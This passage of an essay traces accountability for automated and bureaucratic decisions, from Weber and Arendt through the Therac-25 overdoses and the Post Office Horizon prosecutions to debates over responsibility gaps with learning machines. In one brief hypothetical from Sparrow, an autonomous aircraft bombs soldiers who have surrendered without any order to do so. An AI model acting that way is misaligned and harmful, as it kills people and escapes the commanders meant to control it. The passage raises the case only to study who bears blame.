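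Owners were already paying when their property was involved in a death, but in 1846 Parliament changed what someone had to show before they paid. An inquest jury had asked which object was involved and what it was worth, whereas a civil court asked whether a person or company had been careless and how much the family had lost. The new questions are fairer to a careful owner and more closely tied to blame. They are also harder for a bereaved family to answer, since the company, unlike the widow, knows why it put the coaches next to the engine.

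### Officials who owe reasons

The German sociologist Max Weber, who died in 1920, saw the growth of government offices as part of a much longer change that he called the disenchantment of the world. People in a disenchanted world believe that it can be explained, even when they don't know the explanation themselves. Weber's example was a tram passenger who has no idea what makes the tram move but believes that anyone who wanted to find out could. In the passage that Sarid and Ben-Zvi quote, Weber says this belief means that people are not "ruled by mysterious, unpredictable forces".

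In *Bureaucracy*, Weber wrote that a system of "rationally debatable" reasons stands behind every official act. The official either applies a rule to the case or weighs ends against means. If an office refuses a pension because the applicant has paid contributions for nine years and the rule requires ten, the applicant can dispute the count or the reading of the rule. A subject whose king had refused a favour out of dislike had no count or rule to dispute. Weber also contrasted bureaucracy with "popular justice", in which people usually do not ask for reasons. An English jury fits that description rather well.

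Weber often compared bureaucracy to a machine, and he meant much of this as praise. Bureaucracy was precise and fast, and it worked by calculable rules "without regard for persons". He also mentioned the image of the judge as an automaton that takes in documents and fees at the top and produces a verdict, with reasons, at the bottom. Lawyers of his time angrily rejected this image, and Weber thought this was perhaps because a fully bureaucratic justice would come close to it. He acknowledged that formal equality did little for people without property, who wanted courts and offices to improve their chances in life.

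Weber's principle of organisation is separate from the legal duty to give reasons to the person affected. That duty developed unevenly, and the law still does not require reasons for every official decision. In *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies*, a case about a judge's failure to explain a decision, the English Court of Appeal gave two grounds for the duty: fairness requires that the losing party know why it lost, and a judge who has to state reasons is more likely to base the decision on the evidence.

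American courts have controlled government agencies by enforcing the duty to give reasons. In 1983 the Supreme Court set aside an agency's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because the agency had not explained why it did not simply require airbags. In 2019 the Court sent back the Secretary of Commerce's plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census because his stated reason seemed contrived. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that agencies must offer "genuine justifications for important decisions". Sarid and Ben-Zvi stress that the Court wanted to know what had actually persuaded the Secretary, so a good argument devised afterwards would not have been enough.

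### Arendt and rule by nobody

A government can have reasons for everything it does and still leave people with nobody to hold responsible. Weber described the official as a small cog in a mechanism that only the people at the top can start or stop. He noticed that the mechanism would work for almost anyone who gained control of it. An enemy occupying a country would need to replace only the top officials, and the rest would carry on.

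Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who had fled Nazi Germany, drew a harsher conclusion in *On Violence* (1970). She called bureaucracy "rule by nobody" because it is an intricate system of offices in which no person or group can be held responsible. Arendt argued that if tyranny is government that does not have to account for itself, as people have traditionally understood it, then rule by nobody is the most tyrannical kind, since there is no one who can even be asked to answer for what is done.

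Arendt's objection applies even to the well-run pension office. The clerk who refuses the application can cite the ten-year rule. The person who drafted the rule never saw the application, and the minister who signed the rule has since left. Each can give a good reason for their own part, but nobody will answer to the applicant for the refusal as a whole. This is the problem of many hands, which can arise without any automated system.

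Arendt did not think rule by nobody excused the people involved. Writing in 1964 about the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised deportations to the Nazi death camps, she pointed out that a court tries a person and not a system. A defendant who says he was only a cog has to explain why he became one and why he stayed one. Rule by nobody is therefore better understood as describing what people experience when they look for someone to answer for a decision, and it does not show that nobody is responsible.

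### Harari's history of authority

The historian Yuval Noah Harari fits many of these changes into a single sequence. In *Homo Deus* (2016), he begins with animist foragers, who treated animals, trees and rocks as beings like themselves, and continues with farming societies that looked to gods. He describes the later stages in an interview about the book, The WorldPost's *Human History ‘Will End When Men Become Gods’*. In his account, authority used to come down from above the clouds to "the pope, the king or the czar". Over the last two or three centuries it moved to human feelings, so voters' emotions decided politics and customers' wishes drove markets. Harari says it is now moving to data and to whoever can analyse it, a belief he calls dataism.

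Harari illustrates the last stage with an application for a loan or a job. The company says that its algorithm rejected the application. When asked why, the company says it doesn't know, and that it would not need an algorithm if its staff could read the data as well. He expects such systems to discriminate against individuals as well as groups. A person whom the algorithm marks down for a unique combination of details could not start a political movement, because nobody else would share the grievance.

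The sequence is mainly about why people accept a decision as legitimate, which is separate from who makes it. The ordeal's legitimacy came from God, but neighbours chose whom to accuse and a person judged the burn. A modern government's legitimacy comes from the voters, but an official decides the pension claim from a file. In Harari's example, somebody at the company chose the algorithm and decided to follow it. Even if people now revere data as they once revered God, we still have to work out who should answer for the refusal.

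The dates also fit Harari's sequence poorly. Judgment in English criminal trials passed from God to local men around 1220, roughly five centuries before Harari's age of feelings, and those men still swore their oath to God. Weber, writing in the middle of that age, thought bureaucracy developed more perfectly the more completely it removed love and hatred from official business. Harari could reply that he is describing a society's highest values, not its office routines. That seems fair, but it makes the sequence less useful for understanding a refused loan.

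Harari qualifies his summary by saying there is a good chance that the algorithms' supreme authority will be "just a myth", which people will believe anyway. If he is right, algorithmic authority would resemble the ordeal more closely than his sequence alone suggests, because the belief would protect whoever runs the system from being questioned.

A review of *Homo Deus* in Public Discourse complains that Harari cannot decide whether he is making predictions. He writes that the war against death "seems to be inevitable" but also that he is only discussing present choices. His account of algorithms has the same ambiguity. The people who buy and install algorithms can be asked to defend that choice, unless the rise of algorithms is inevitable and nobody in particular chose it. The reviewer also objects that Harari uses "religion" for any talk about values, a definition so loose that calling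 trust in data a religion means little.

The reviewer objects most sharply to Harari's claim that living things, including humans, are bundles of algorithms with no self. If so, the reviewer asks, who wrote the book? It is also hard to see why anyone should blame a banker and not the loan model if the banker is only another bundle of algorithms. Harari does not fully commit to the claim, though, and ends the book by asking whether organisms really are just algorithms.

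### Could algorithms re-enchant the state?

Sarid and Ben-Zvi make a narrower claim about government agencies that use algorithms whose predictions people cannot check. Weber's tram passenger could find out how the tram works, but a person refused bail because of an inscrutable prediction could not find out why, even with unlimited time. If agencies come to use these algorithms for benefits, bail and immigration, most people will eventually face such a decision or hear of one from a relative. If such decisions become common enough, they suggest, citizens may experience the state as something mysterious that rules them.

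They call this the re-enchantment of the artificial. Agencies adopt the algorithms to be more rational, and the algorithms can take account of far more data than any official, so this would not be a return to magic in the ordinary sense. Weber thought that people in a disenchanted world could in principle control everything by calculation. When an agency uses an inscrutable algorithm, the algorithm does the calculation instead of people.

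Some scholars reply that it is enough for officials to explain how the designers built and tested the system. Sarid and Ben-Zvi ask us to imagine a human administrator who refuses someone a benefit and will say only who appointed her, under which laws, and how she guards against bias. All of this may be true and useful, but the applicant still does not know why the administrator refused.

Another reply is that human minds are black boxes too. One response is to distinguish the causes of a decision from the reasons for it. Suppose a woman who cannot digest lactose turns down a piece of cake because she thinks it contains milk. That is her reason even if she is wrong about the milk, and someone who knows the recipe can correct her. Her brain activity also explains the refusal in a sense, but nobody asks officials for that kind of explanation. People do sometimes give false reasons, and courts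 can look behind an agency's official account when there is strong evidence of bad faith.

This is a good answer for officials, but it is less complete for juries. Jurors have reasons of the relevant kind, yet in England it is now a crime to ask them about their deliberations. A convicted defendant learns about as much from the word "guilty" as a loan applicant learns from a low score. The English have lived with unexplained verdicts for some eight centuries and, as far as one can tell, have not come to see their courts as magical. Perhaps that is because they can imagine being jurors themselves and anyone in the public gallery hears the same evidence. If so, a missing explanation is not enough to re-enchant the state, and it also matters how foreign the decision-maker seems and how much of its evidence people can see.

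The evidence for re-enchantment is still thin. Sarid and Ben-Zvi cite research on people who describe themselves online as "blessed by the algorithm", and on engineers who talk about AI in religious terms. These examples come from private life, where much less is at stake, and Sarid and Ben-Zvi accept that most encounters with AI do not have this effect. They cannot say how many official decisions it would take to cause re-enchantment, and they present it as a danger rather than a forecast.

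Even so, they think the gain in accuracy is possibly, "or even likely", worth the loss of explanation. An agency that sends its inspectors to the right factories may prevent injuries, and a good explanation for inspecting the wrong ones would do little for the workers who were hurt. They mainly want governments to accept this loss knowingly, and they suggest that it might be better for a law to authorise such algorithms expressly. An official who must assess whether a defendant is dangerous, and who relies on a score she cannot explain, will struggle to show that she did her duty. If the law requires her to use the score, she can show this easily. The defendant could then complain to the legislature that passed the law, but still would not know why the score was high.

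## Blaming the computer: from the 1970s to the Post Office scandal

People have blamed computers for mistakes for about as long as offices have used them. Hill, in *Articulation of Decision Responsibility*, recalls when an absurdly large property tax bill was blamed on "computer error". The phrase leaves out whoever wrote the program, typed in the figures or failed to check the bill. Programs then followed rules that people had written line by line, so in principle somebody could have read them and found the mistake.

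### Two warnings from the 1970s

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who created the 1966 chatbot ELIZA, warned in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that many large programs had become incomprehensible even to the people who maintained them. Teams wrote these programs over several years and patched them whenever something went wrong. By the time an organisation depended on one, many of its programmers had left and nobody knew all of its rules. Weizenbaum thought that leaders who relied on such programs had given up their responsibility without anyone else taking it on.

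One of his examples was the secret American bombing of Cambodia. Pentagon staff had set up computers to turn genuine strike reports into false ones, which senior officials read and believed. When this came out, Admiral Thomas Moorer, the country's highest-ranking officer, complained that he had become a slave to the computers. But somebody had given the computers their instructions, and a person who understood the program could have said what those instructions were.

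The other warning is a training slide, supposedly from IBM in 1979, which says that "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore must never make a management decision. The slide may well be genuine, but its date and origin rest on one person's word, even though the philosopher Trystan Goetze repeats the attribution in the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* and IBM's own website has quoted the line as coming from a 1979 training manual. According to Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, the image seems to have first appeared online in February 2017, when a Twitter user posted it and said it came from internal training. The page had turned up among their father's work papers, and a flood destroyed it in 2019. An IBM archivist searched several times and found no copy, though branch offices apparently often produced material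 that nobody archived.

The slide's conclusion also assumes that whoever makes a decision must be the one who answers for it. But a company could let a computer decide and hold the manager who installed it accountable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher James Moor took a more permissive view in 1979. He wanted people to test, case by case, how competent a computer was at making a decision and what would follow from letting it decide. The only decisions he ruled out altogether were those about our basic goals and values.

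### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, nobody officially investigated the accidents, so the record of how AECL developed the software is incomplete.

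The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons, which magnets spread over a safe area. For deeper tumours it used a current about 100 times stronger and aimed it at a target that turned the electrons into X-rays. A filter then evened out the X-rays and absorbed much of their energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The great danger was that the strong beam would come on without the target and filter in place. The earlier Therac-20 had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

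On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor back up, corrected the entry and started the treatment. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and checked for changes only at the start of that period. The screen showed the corrected entry, but because she had finished the correction within those eight seconds, one part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the X-ray settings.

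The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. It also showed that the patient had received far too low a dose. The operator was used to harmless stoppages (a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days), so she pressed "P" to proceed. The patient had felt as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back, and he was getting up to find help when the second dose hit him. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Simulations later suggested he had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads on a spot about a centimetre across, instead of the prescribed 180. He died five months later. In April the same error burned another patient on the same machine, and he died within three weeks.

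The last overdose, at Yakima in Washington state, came from a different mistake. While the operator was setting up a treatment, the program repeatedly added one to a counter that could hold no number above 255, so every 256th addition returned it to zero. When the counter was at zero, the program skipped its check of the turntable. The operator happened to press the "set" button at that moment, and the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. AECL corrected the mistake by having the program store a fixed number instead of adding one each time.

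### What AECL told the hospitals

After the first overdose, in Marietta, Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could run in electron mode without spreading the beam. AECL's engineers replied three days later that it could not. After the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, the company blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the fault. It modified the machines and told hospitals that safety had improved "by at least five orders of magnitude". Its letter asking American users to check the turntable did not mention that a patient had been hurt.

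Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make the machine require a full reset after a dose fault. AECL instead reduced the number of times an operator could simply press "P" from five to three. A consultant, the regulator and the Hamilton clinic's lawyer all recommended a separate device to check the turntable. AECL did not install one until after the later accidents.

In early 1986, the hospital in Yakima asked AECL about a patient with striped burns on her hip. AECL replied with two pages of reasons why the Therac-25 could not have caused them. It added that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage", though it knew about the Hamilton accident. The hospital staff had no reason to doubt this, so they looked for other causes. They X-rayed the patient's heating pad, but its wires did not match the stripes.

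AECL also told the hospital in Tyler that an overdose was impossible, and suggested that the first patient there had suffered an electric shock. After the second accident, Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They repeated it until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will, and found that it depended on the speed of typing. AECL could not reproduce the fault until Hager explained this. It then wrote to hospitals, telling them to remove the cap from the up-arrow key and tape over the contacts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter did not describe the defect or the danger.

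The Therac-25 accidents are hard to blame on one person. A single programmer wrote the software, but the same error existed in the Therac-20, where hardware interlocks prevented overdoses and the error only blew fuses. A physicist in Chicago noticed this because the fuses blew whenever a new class of students started using the machine. Whoever left the interlocks out of the Therac-25 shares the blame, as do the people who left software errors out of the 1983 safety analysis and the managers who had no procedure for following up reports of injuries. The hospital in Tyler also treated a patient whom staff could not see or hear. Any one of these failures alone might have killed nobody, and Leveson and Turner consider it a serious mistake to attribute such an accident to a single cause.

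This reasoning is a better excuse for the overdoses than for the letters. Somebody at AECL wrote to Yakima that there had been no similar injuries, and the company could have checked that claim against its own files. Making the claim did not require an unlucky combination of other people's mistakes.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She started from the idea that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it through some fault of their own, and that accountable people step forward to answer for it. She feared that computers would produce more and more harms that nobody would answer for. She and three co-authors later revisited the four barriers in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022).

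The first barrier is the problem of many hands. Nissenbaum argues that the person at fault is often far removed from the person who sets off the harm. At Tyler the operator pressed the key, but the fault lay in code and design choices made years earlier in Canada. Reusing software involves even more people. The Therac-25's program grew out of the Therac-6's, which a French company had begun, and borrowed routines from the Therac-20. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know about the Therac-20 routines until after the accidents.

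Nissenbaum's second barrier is the habit of excusing bugs as inevitable. Complex programs do nearly always contain errors, and Leveson and Turner agree that "there is always another software bug", but they conclude that engineers should design machines so that one bug cannot kill anyone. The Therac-20 shows that AECL knew how to do this. Cooper and colleagues point out that the excuse is more plausible for systems that learn from data. A developer who promises that a skin cancer detector is right 94% of the time can describe each missed tumour as one of the expected errors.

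People can also use the computer as a scapegoat. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since the bullet helped cause the death but had no intentions. Hill thinks ordinary language encourages the mistake, because we say that a program "decides" when it only carries out choices its designers made earlier. This barrier fits the Therac-25 less well than the others. AECL blamed a switch for the Hamilton overdose, but it told Yakima and Tyler that the machine could not have caused the injuries there. People suspected the patient's disease, the wiring and a heating pad instead. They were tempted to call the accidents "software errors" only after somebody had found the errors, and that label did not explain why the machine had no interlocks.

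The last barrier is ownership without liability, where companies claim strong rights over their software but disclaim responsibility for what it does. AECL refused to show the source code to the hospitals, whose patients bore the risk. Injured patients and their families sued, so the company did not escape liability altogether. In one case, lawyers tried to question the programmer under oath, but the parties settled first. Nobody outside AECL seems to have learned what training the programmer had.

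That settlement shows why Nissenbaum wanted to keep accountability separate from the duty to compensate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of her remedies was to assume that somebody is accountable for a malfunction unless a careful inquiry finds nobody at fault. She also wanted the profession to write standards for safer and more reliable software, so that a court could tell an unavoidable bug from a negligent one. And she wanted the law to impose strict liability for defective consumer software and for any software with a large effect on society.

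Under strict liability, an injured person would not have to work out which of the many people involved was at fault. Cooper and colleagues add that it gives those best placed to prevent harm a reason to take extraordinary care. It would probably have made AECL more willing to fit interlocks, which cost little compared with six lawsuits. But it might not have made the company more candid, since a firm that must pay for every overdose has more reason to deny that one happened. Goetze wrote in 2023 that such rules had not been adopted in computing, though the European Union has since adopted presumptions that favour claimants.

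### Horizon and the subpostmasters

Trust in computers can also lead people to doubt their own correct information. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Two warships nearby had correctly identified the plane as civilian. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their captains did not object because they thought the *Vincennes*'s advanced computer system had given its crew information that the other ships lacked.

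In Britain, courts trusted an accounting system in much the same way. The Post Office began installing Horizon, supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters run most of these branches, and the Post Office held them liable when a branch had less cash than Horizon showed. Some of the shortfalls existed only in Horizon. At a Scottish branch in 2015, the screen froze while someone was recording a delivery of £8,000. Each further press of the Enter key recorded the delivery again. Horizon ended up counting it four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

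Many subpostmasters who rang the Post Office's helpline remember hearing that nobody else was having trouble, which is roughly what AECL told Yakima. Some made up the shortfalls from their savings. Others signed accounts they knew to be wrong so that they could open the next day, which exposed them to charges of false accounting. Hundreds were wrongfully convicted of stealing between 1999 and 2015, according to the Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* (2026). In total, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting or fraud in cases involving Horizon. The Post Office, the supposed victim, investigated and prosecuted about 700 of these cases itself.

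A change in the law helped the Post Office rely on computer records in its prosecutions. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing the section. It thought the requirement was hard to meet for complex systems, and that most computer errors were either obvious or came from what people had typed in. Parliament repealed the section, and from 2000 criminal courts in England and Wales returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not.

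In principle, a defendant could defeat the presumption by producing such evidence, after which the prosecution had to prove that the system was reliable. But the Post Office and Fujitsu held nearly all of that evidence. Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, stood trial in 2010 for stealing about £74,000. Her expert asked for more of Horizon's records than the Post Office would hand over, and the judge let the trial go ahead. Shortly before the trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff had met to discuss a fault that produced wrong branch accounts, and had warned in writing that it could affect cases in which subpostmasters disputed Horizon's figures. Nobody told Misra's lawyers. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

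In 2019 the High Court ruled on a claim by 555 subpostmasters. It found that Horizon contained errors that could cause shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It said the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating every shortfall as a real loss that the accused had to disprove.

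In Bovens's terms, the court was a forum with every power it needed, but it demanded the explanation from the wrong actor. The subpostmaster had to account for a figure that only the Post Office and Fujitsu could investigate. Nissenbaum's remedy was to hold the makers of defective software liable even without fault, but the Post Office in practice imposed that liability on the people who had to use the software.

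### Redress and reform by late 2026

Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland by a single act in May 2024, and Scotland soon did the same. The act did not cover the cases of about 100 subpostmasters whom the Department for Work and Pensions had prosecuted over benefit fraud with the Post Office's support. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July that the department's reviews of those cases were running late.

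Compensation has been slow. The 555 claimants settled for £57.75 million in 2019, but most of this went on legal costs and repaying the investors who funded the case. The Post Office and the government later set up several schemes, which had paid out more than £1 billion by June 2025. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes the process as adversarial and attributes this largely to the Post Office's own approach, not just to its lawyers. In 2026 a parliamentary committee told ministers to clear the remaining claims in one scheme by the end of the year. It also urged Fujitsu to make an interim payment immediately. In January 2024 Fujitsu had accepted a moral obligation to contribute.

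A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. The volume covered the harm people suffered and their compensation, and left the question of who was at fault for later. Hyde counts at least seven suicides, while the inquiry thought there may have been 13 or more. The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) provides a public dashboard of the inquiry's recommendations. Police are investigating possible perjury and perverting the course of justice, but said in 2025 that any trials were unlikely before 2028, almost thirty years after the first branches received Horizon.

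The 2024 act quashed convictions but did not change the presumption that had helped to produce them. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it. Abolishing it altogether might force prosecutors to prove the reliability of every breath test and phone record. Bringing back the old section 69 might not help much. In 1993 the House of Lords held that a store detective who knew how the shop's tills normally worked could vouch for them, so a Fujitsu engineer could presumably have vouched for Horizon.

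In 2020, a group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, made a more promising proposal. They suggested that anyone relying on a computer's records should first disclose its known errors and how its owner had managed them. In Misra's case, this would have obliged the Post Office to reveal the fault its staff had just discussed.

### Systems that people could have inspected

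Weizenbaum was right that an organisation can lose track of its own software. AECL had little documentation, and its programmer had left. But the errors could still be found, so in the terms used for loan models, these systems were secret but not inscrutable. Hager found one error through patient work at the keyboard with a colleague, and AECL found the other when it finally searched the code. Fujitsu kept a log of Horizon's known errors throughout the years of prosecutions.

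AECL and the Post Office avoided answering for harm without using machines that learn, although Matthias may be right that such machines are fundamentally different. Both organisations controlled the records, and hospitals and courts believed them, so the people who were harmed had to prove the computer wrong. The 555 subpostmasters eventually did, at a cost of about £46 million.

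## The argument that learning machines leave nobody responsible, 2004 to 2026

People wrote the rules that the Therac-25 and Horizon followed. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn are different because their behaviour depends partly on rules that nobody wrote. He concluded that they would sometimes do harm for which it would be unjust to blame anyone. Philosophers have since disputed nearly every step of the argument, and in 2026 two researchers tried to turn it into a mathematical theorem.

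### Matthias's argument

We usually divide responsibility for a machine between its maker and its user. Someone who burns a house down with an ordinary candle is responsible because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because no user could have expected it. Matthias thinks the maker passes control to the user through an operating manual, written or unwritten, that describes what the machine will do. No manual can do this for a machine that keeps learning while in use.

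His argument has six steps:

1. It is just to blame a person for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. The user of an ordinary machine has this knowledge and control while the machine works as the manual describes. When it does not, the manufacturer is responsible.
3. A machine that learns during use changes its own rules in response to its surroundings.
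4. Neither the manufacturer nor the user can therefore predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
5. It is therefore unjust to blame either of them for some of the harm it does, and nobody else had more control than they did.
6. Society will not give up such machines, so it will face harms that seem to call for blame but for which it cannot justly blame anyone.

One of Matthias's examples is a group of lifts in an office tower. Their software uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and favours the ones that work well. Suppose a conference fills the 34th floor for a week. The software learns that people wait less if empty cars stay at that floor, so it begins to keep them there. When the conference ends, this no longer works well, and the software has to try different actions again. While it does, an executive waits half an hour, misses a meeting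 and loses a lot of money.

The manufacturer could not have predicted the error, because it depended on how people had used this particular building. The manufacturer also could not have removed it in advance, because the lifts have to try worse options to learn which are better. It may even have proved that the lifts will eventually settle on a good pattern. The building's manager only switched the lifts on.

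Matthias sees the lifts as one stage in programmers' long loss of control. A programmer can read every line of a conventional program and correct it. Someone who builds a neural network can only test it, and if the network goes on learning, the test results soon apply only to an earlier version. Some programs are written by other programs, and some agents act where their makers cannot see them.

The lift company might still know that 97% of its lifts perform within 1% of the best possible level. Matthias says such a figure does not help settle responsibility, because it guarantees nothing about any one lift. This commits him to a strict view of the knowledge that blame requires. If foreseeing a general kind of harm is enough, a company that knows a few people will wait far too long has foreseen enough. He concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts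 without a proper warning. He calls this "a different point", but many of his critics think it is the main one.

Many current systems also differ from the lifts in that they stop learning before they are put to use. This is normally true of a bank's loan model, so the bank can test the same version it will later use to refuse applicants, even if it cannot explain each refusal. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) reports that later writers on the gap have worried most about systems that are opaque, complex and unpredictable, whether or not they keep learning.

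### Robot weapons and the wish to punish

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The programmers may have warned the army that the system could choose the wrong targets. Sparrow also thought that if the aircraft really makes its own choices, blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commander gave no order to attack these soldiers, and the more independent the aircraft is, the less the commander's orders determine what it does. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer.

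Matthias expected society to keep using learning machines and change its moral and legal practices. Sparrow concluded instead that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes.

Sparrow's argument applies only to machines independent enough that their choices are not the commander's but unable to take responsibility for those choices. He compared such a machine to a child soldier. The comparison suggests an objection, since we readily blame an officer who sends children to fight. Sparrow could answer that we blame the officer for using children at all, not for everything each child then does.

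John Danaher described a related problem in 2016, which he called the retribution gap. People tend to want whoever causes a serious harm to be punished. Danaher argued that as robots cause more of the harm, people will still look for someone to punish, but neither the robots nor their makers will deserve it. People might then find a scapegoat. Making a company pay compensation would not remove this danger, because the victim's family may also want someone punished. Danaher also thought the gap might help people who oppose punishment for its own sake persuade others to give it up.

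### Four gaps in one wrong diagnosis

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think arguments like these treat several different problems as one. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility that people can lose when they use AI. Another of Matthias's examples, a system that learns to recognise lung cancer cells in microscope images, can illustrate all four. Its designers meant it for places without an experienced pathologist. They made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms.

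Suppose a health ministry installs the system in rural clinics, where it wrongly diagnoses a healthy farmer with cancer. He sells his land to pay for treatment in the city. Perhaps nobody is to blame, because the programmers chose the less dangerous kind of error and the doctor at the clinic could not check the result. This is a culpability gap, the kind that Matthias and Sparrow had in mind.

Even if the farmer doesn't want to blame anyone, he may ask the doctor why she told him he had cancer, and all she can say is that the machine reported it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this a moral accountability gap, because people have lost some of their ability to explain their actions to each other.

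A public accountability gap exists if a parliamentary committee asks why the clinics produce so many false alarms and the ministry refers the committee to a private contractor that refuses to disclose how the system works. Officials used to make such decisions themselves and could explain them. Much of their discretion has passed to programmers and data analysts, whose work the public rarely sees.

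The remaining gap is in active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm and promote certain shared values. The engineers may have thought only about missed cancers and never realized they should ask what a false alarm would do to a family without savings. Or they may have thought of it but lacked the training or the courage to press the point.

Separating the gaps makes it easier to see what a remedy can do. If the contractor published its test results, the committee could question the ministry properly, but the doctor still could not explain the diagnosis. Gaps can also arise without machine learning. The Post Office left subpostmasters without an explanation by withholding records of ordinary software. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci hope to reduce all four gaps by designing systems for what they call meaningful human control.

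A failure of active responsibility tends to close the culpability gap, so the gaps do not simply add up. If the engineers should have thought about false alarms and did not, they are to blame, unless they have a good excuse for not knowing what their duties were.

### The decision to use the machine

Several philosophers reply to Matthias by focusing on the decision to use the machine rather than on what it did afterwards. Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that the case for a responsibility gap in war wrongly assumes that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons do harm. A commander may be unable to predict which target a weapon will select but can still decide not to launch it. In 2022, Peter Königs challenged believers in the gap to say more precisely when it arises and why it should worry us.

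Suppose the cancer system wrongly flags 50 of every 1,000 healthy people it tests. The ministry knows roughly how many errors to expect, though not whom they will affect. If a second test would have caught most of them and the ministry left it out to save money, we can blame the ministry for what happened to the farmer without showing that it foresaw the error in his case.

But suppose the ministry paid for the second test and warned patients that mistakes were still possible. Suppose also that many people would have died of undiagnosed cancer without the system. Then the ministry seems to have done nothing wrong, and there is still nobody to blame for the farmer losing his land.

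In 2016 Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued that we already accept harm for which nobody is responsible from other technologies. Bridges, for example, sometimes collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report that Simpson and Müller set two conditions for accepting such harm: the technology must reduce the total risk and keep the risk to each person as low as technically feasible. They added the second condition because a machine that saves many lives overall might do so by putting a few people at greater risk.

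Matthias accepts that some losses are nobody's fault. He describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth and loses it in a hole because of a sandstorm and the long signal delay. He says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the loss. It is not obvious why the lifts are different. Perhaps a harm seems to call for blame when it follows from something that looks like a choice, and a sandstorm doesn't look like one. But Matthias attributes the error to the machine without arguing that the machine deserves blame.

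Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that the comparison with bridges is circular. Engineers have standards for building bridges carefully, so we can tell an unlucky collapse from a negligent one. The dispute is over whether anyone can write comparable standards for AI. They cite the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who warned that the usual legal assumptions about foresight may not fit machines that behave unexpectedly.

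This objection seems right about unfamiliar systems, but it excuses the people who use them less than it might appear to. A ministry that installs a diagnostic system before anyone can say what careful testing would involve has chosen to take a further risk. The decision to deploy probably gives us someone to question in most cases, and quite often someone to blame. The remaining case, in which the ministry was careful and the farmer was unlucky, looks more like an ordinary accident than a new moral problem.

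Daniel Tigard also denies that there is a gap, and recommends a forward-looking kind of responsibility, which means putting things right. People could retrain the cancer system, change the clinic's procedures or take the system out of use. This would help the next patient, but the farmer's complaint is about something that has already happened to him.

### Many hands and group agency

*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap is one of two older problems, depending on how we think about the agency of AI systems. It is the problem of many hands if we look only at individuals. Otherwise, we have to accept that a collective can itself be a responsible agent.

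It may seem odd to blame a bank as well as the people who work there. Christian List and Philip Pettit defended the idea in *Group Agency* (2011), partly by showing that a group's decisions can come apart from the views of its members. Suppose a bank will buy a loan model only if its risk committee finds it both accurate and fair. The three members think as follows:

| | Accurate enough? | Fair enough? | Should the bank buy it? |
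|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Head of lending | Yes | No | No |
| Compliance officer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

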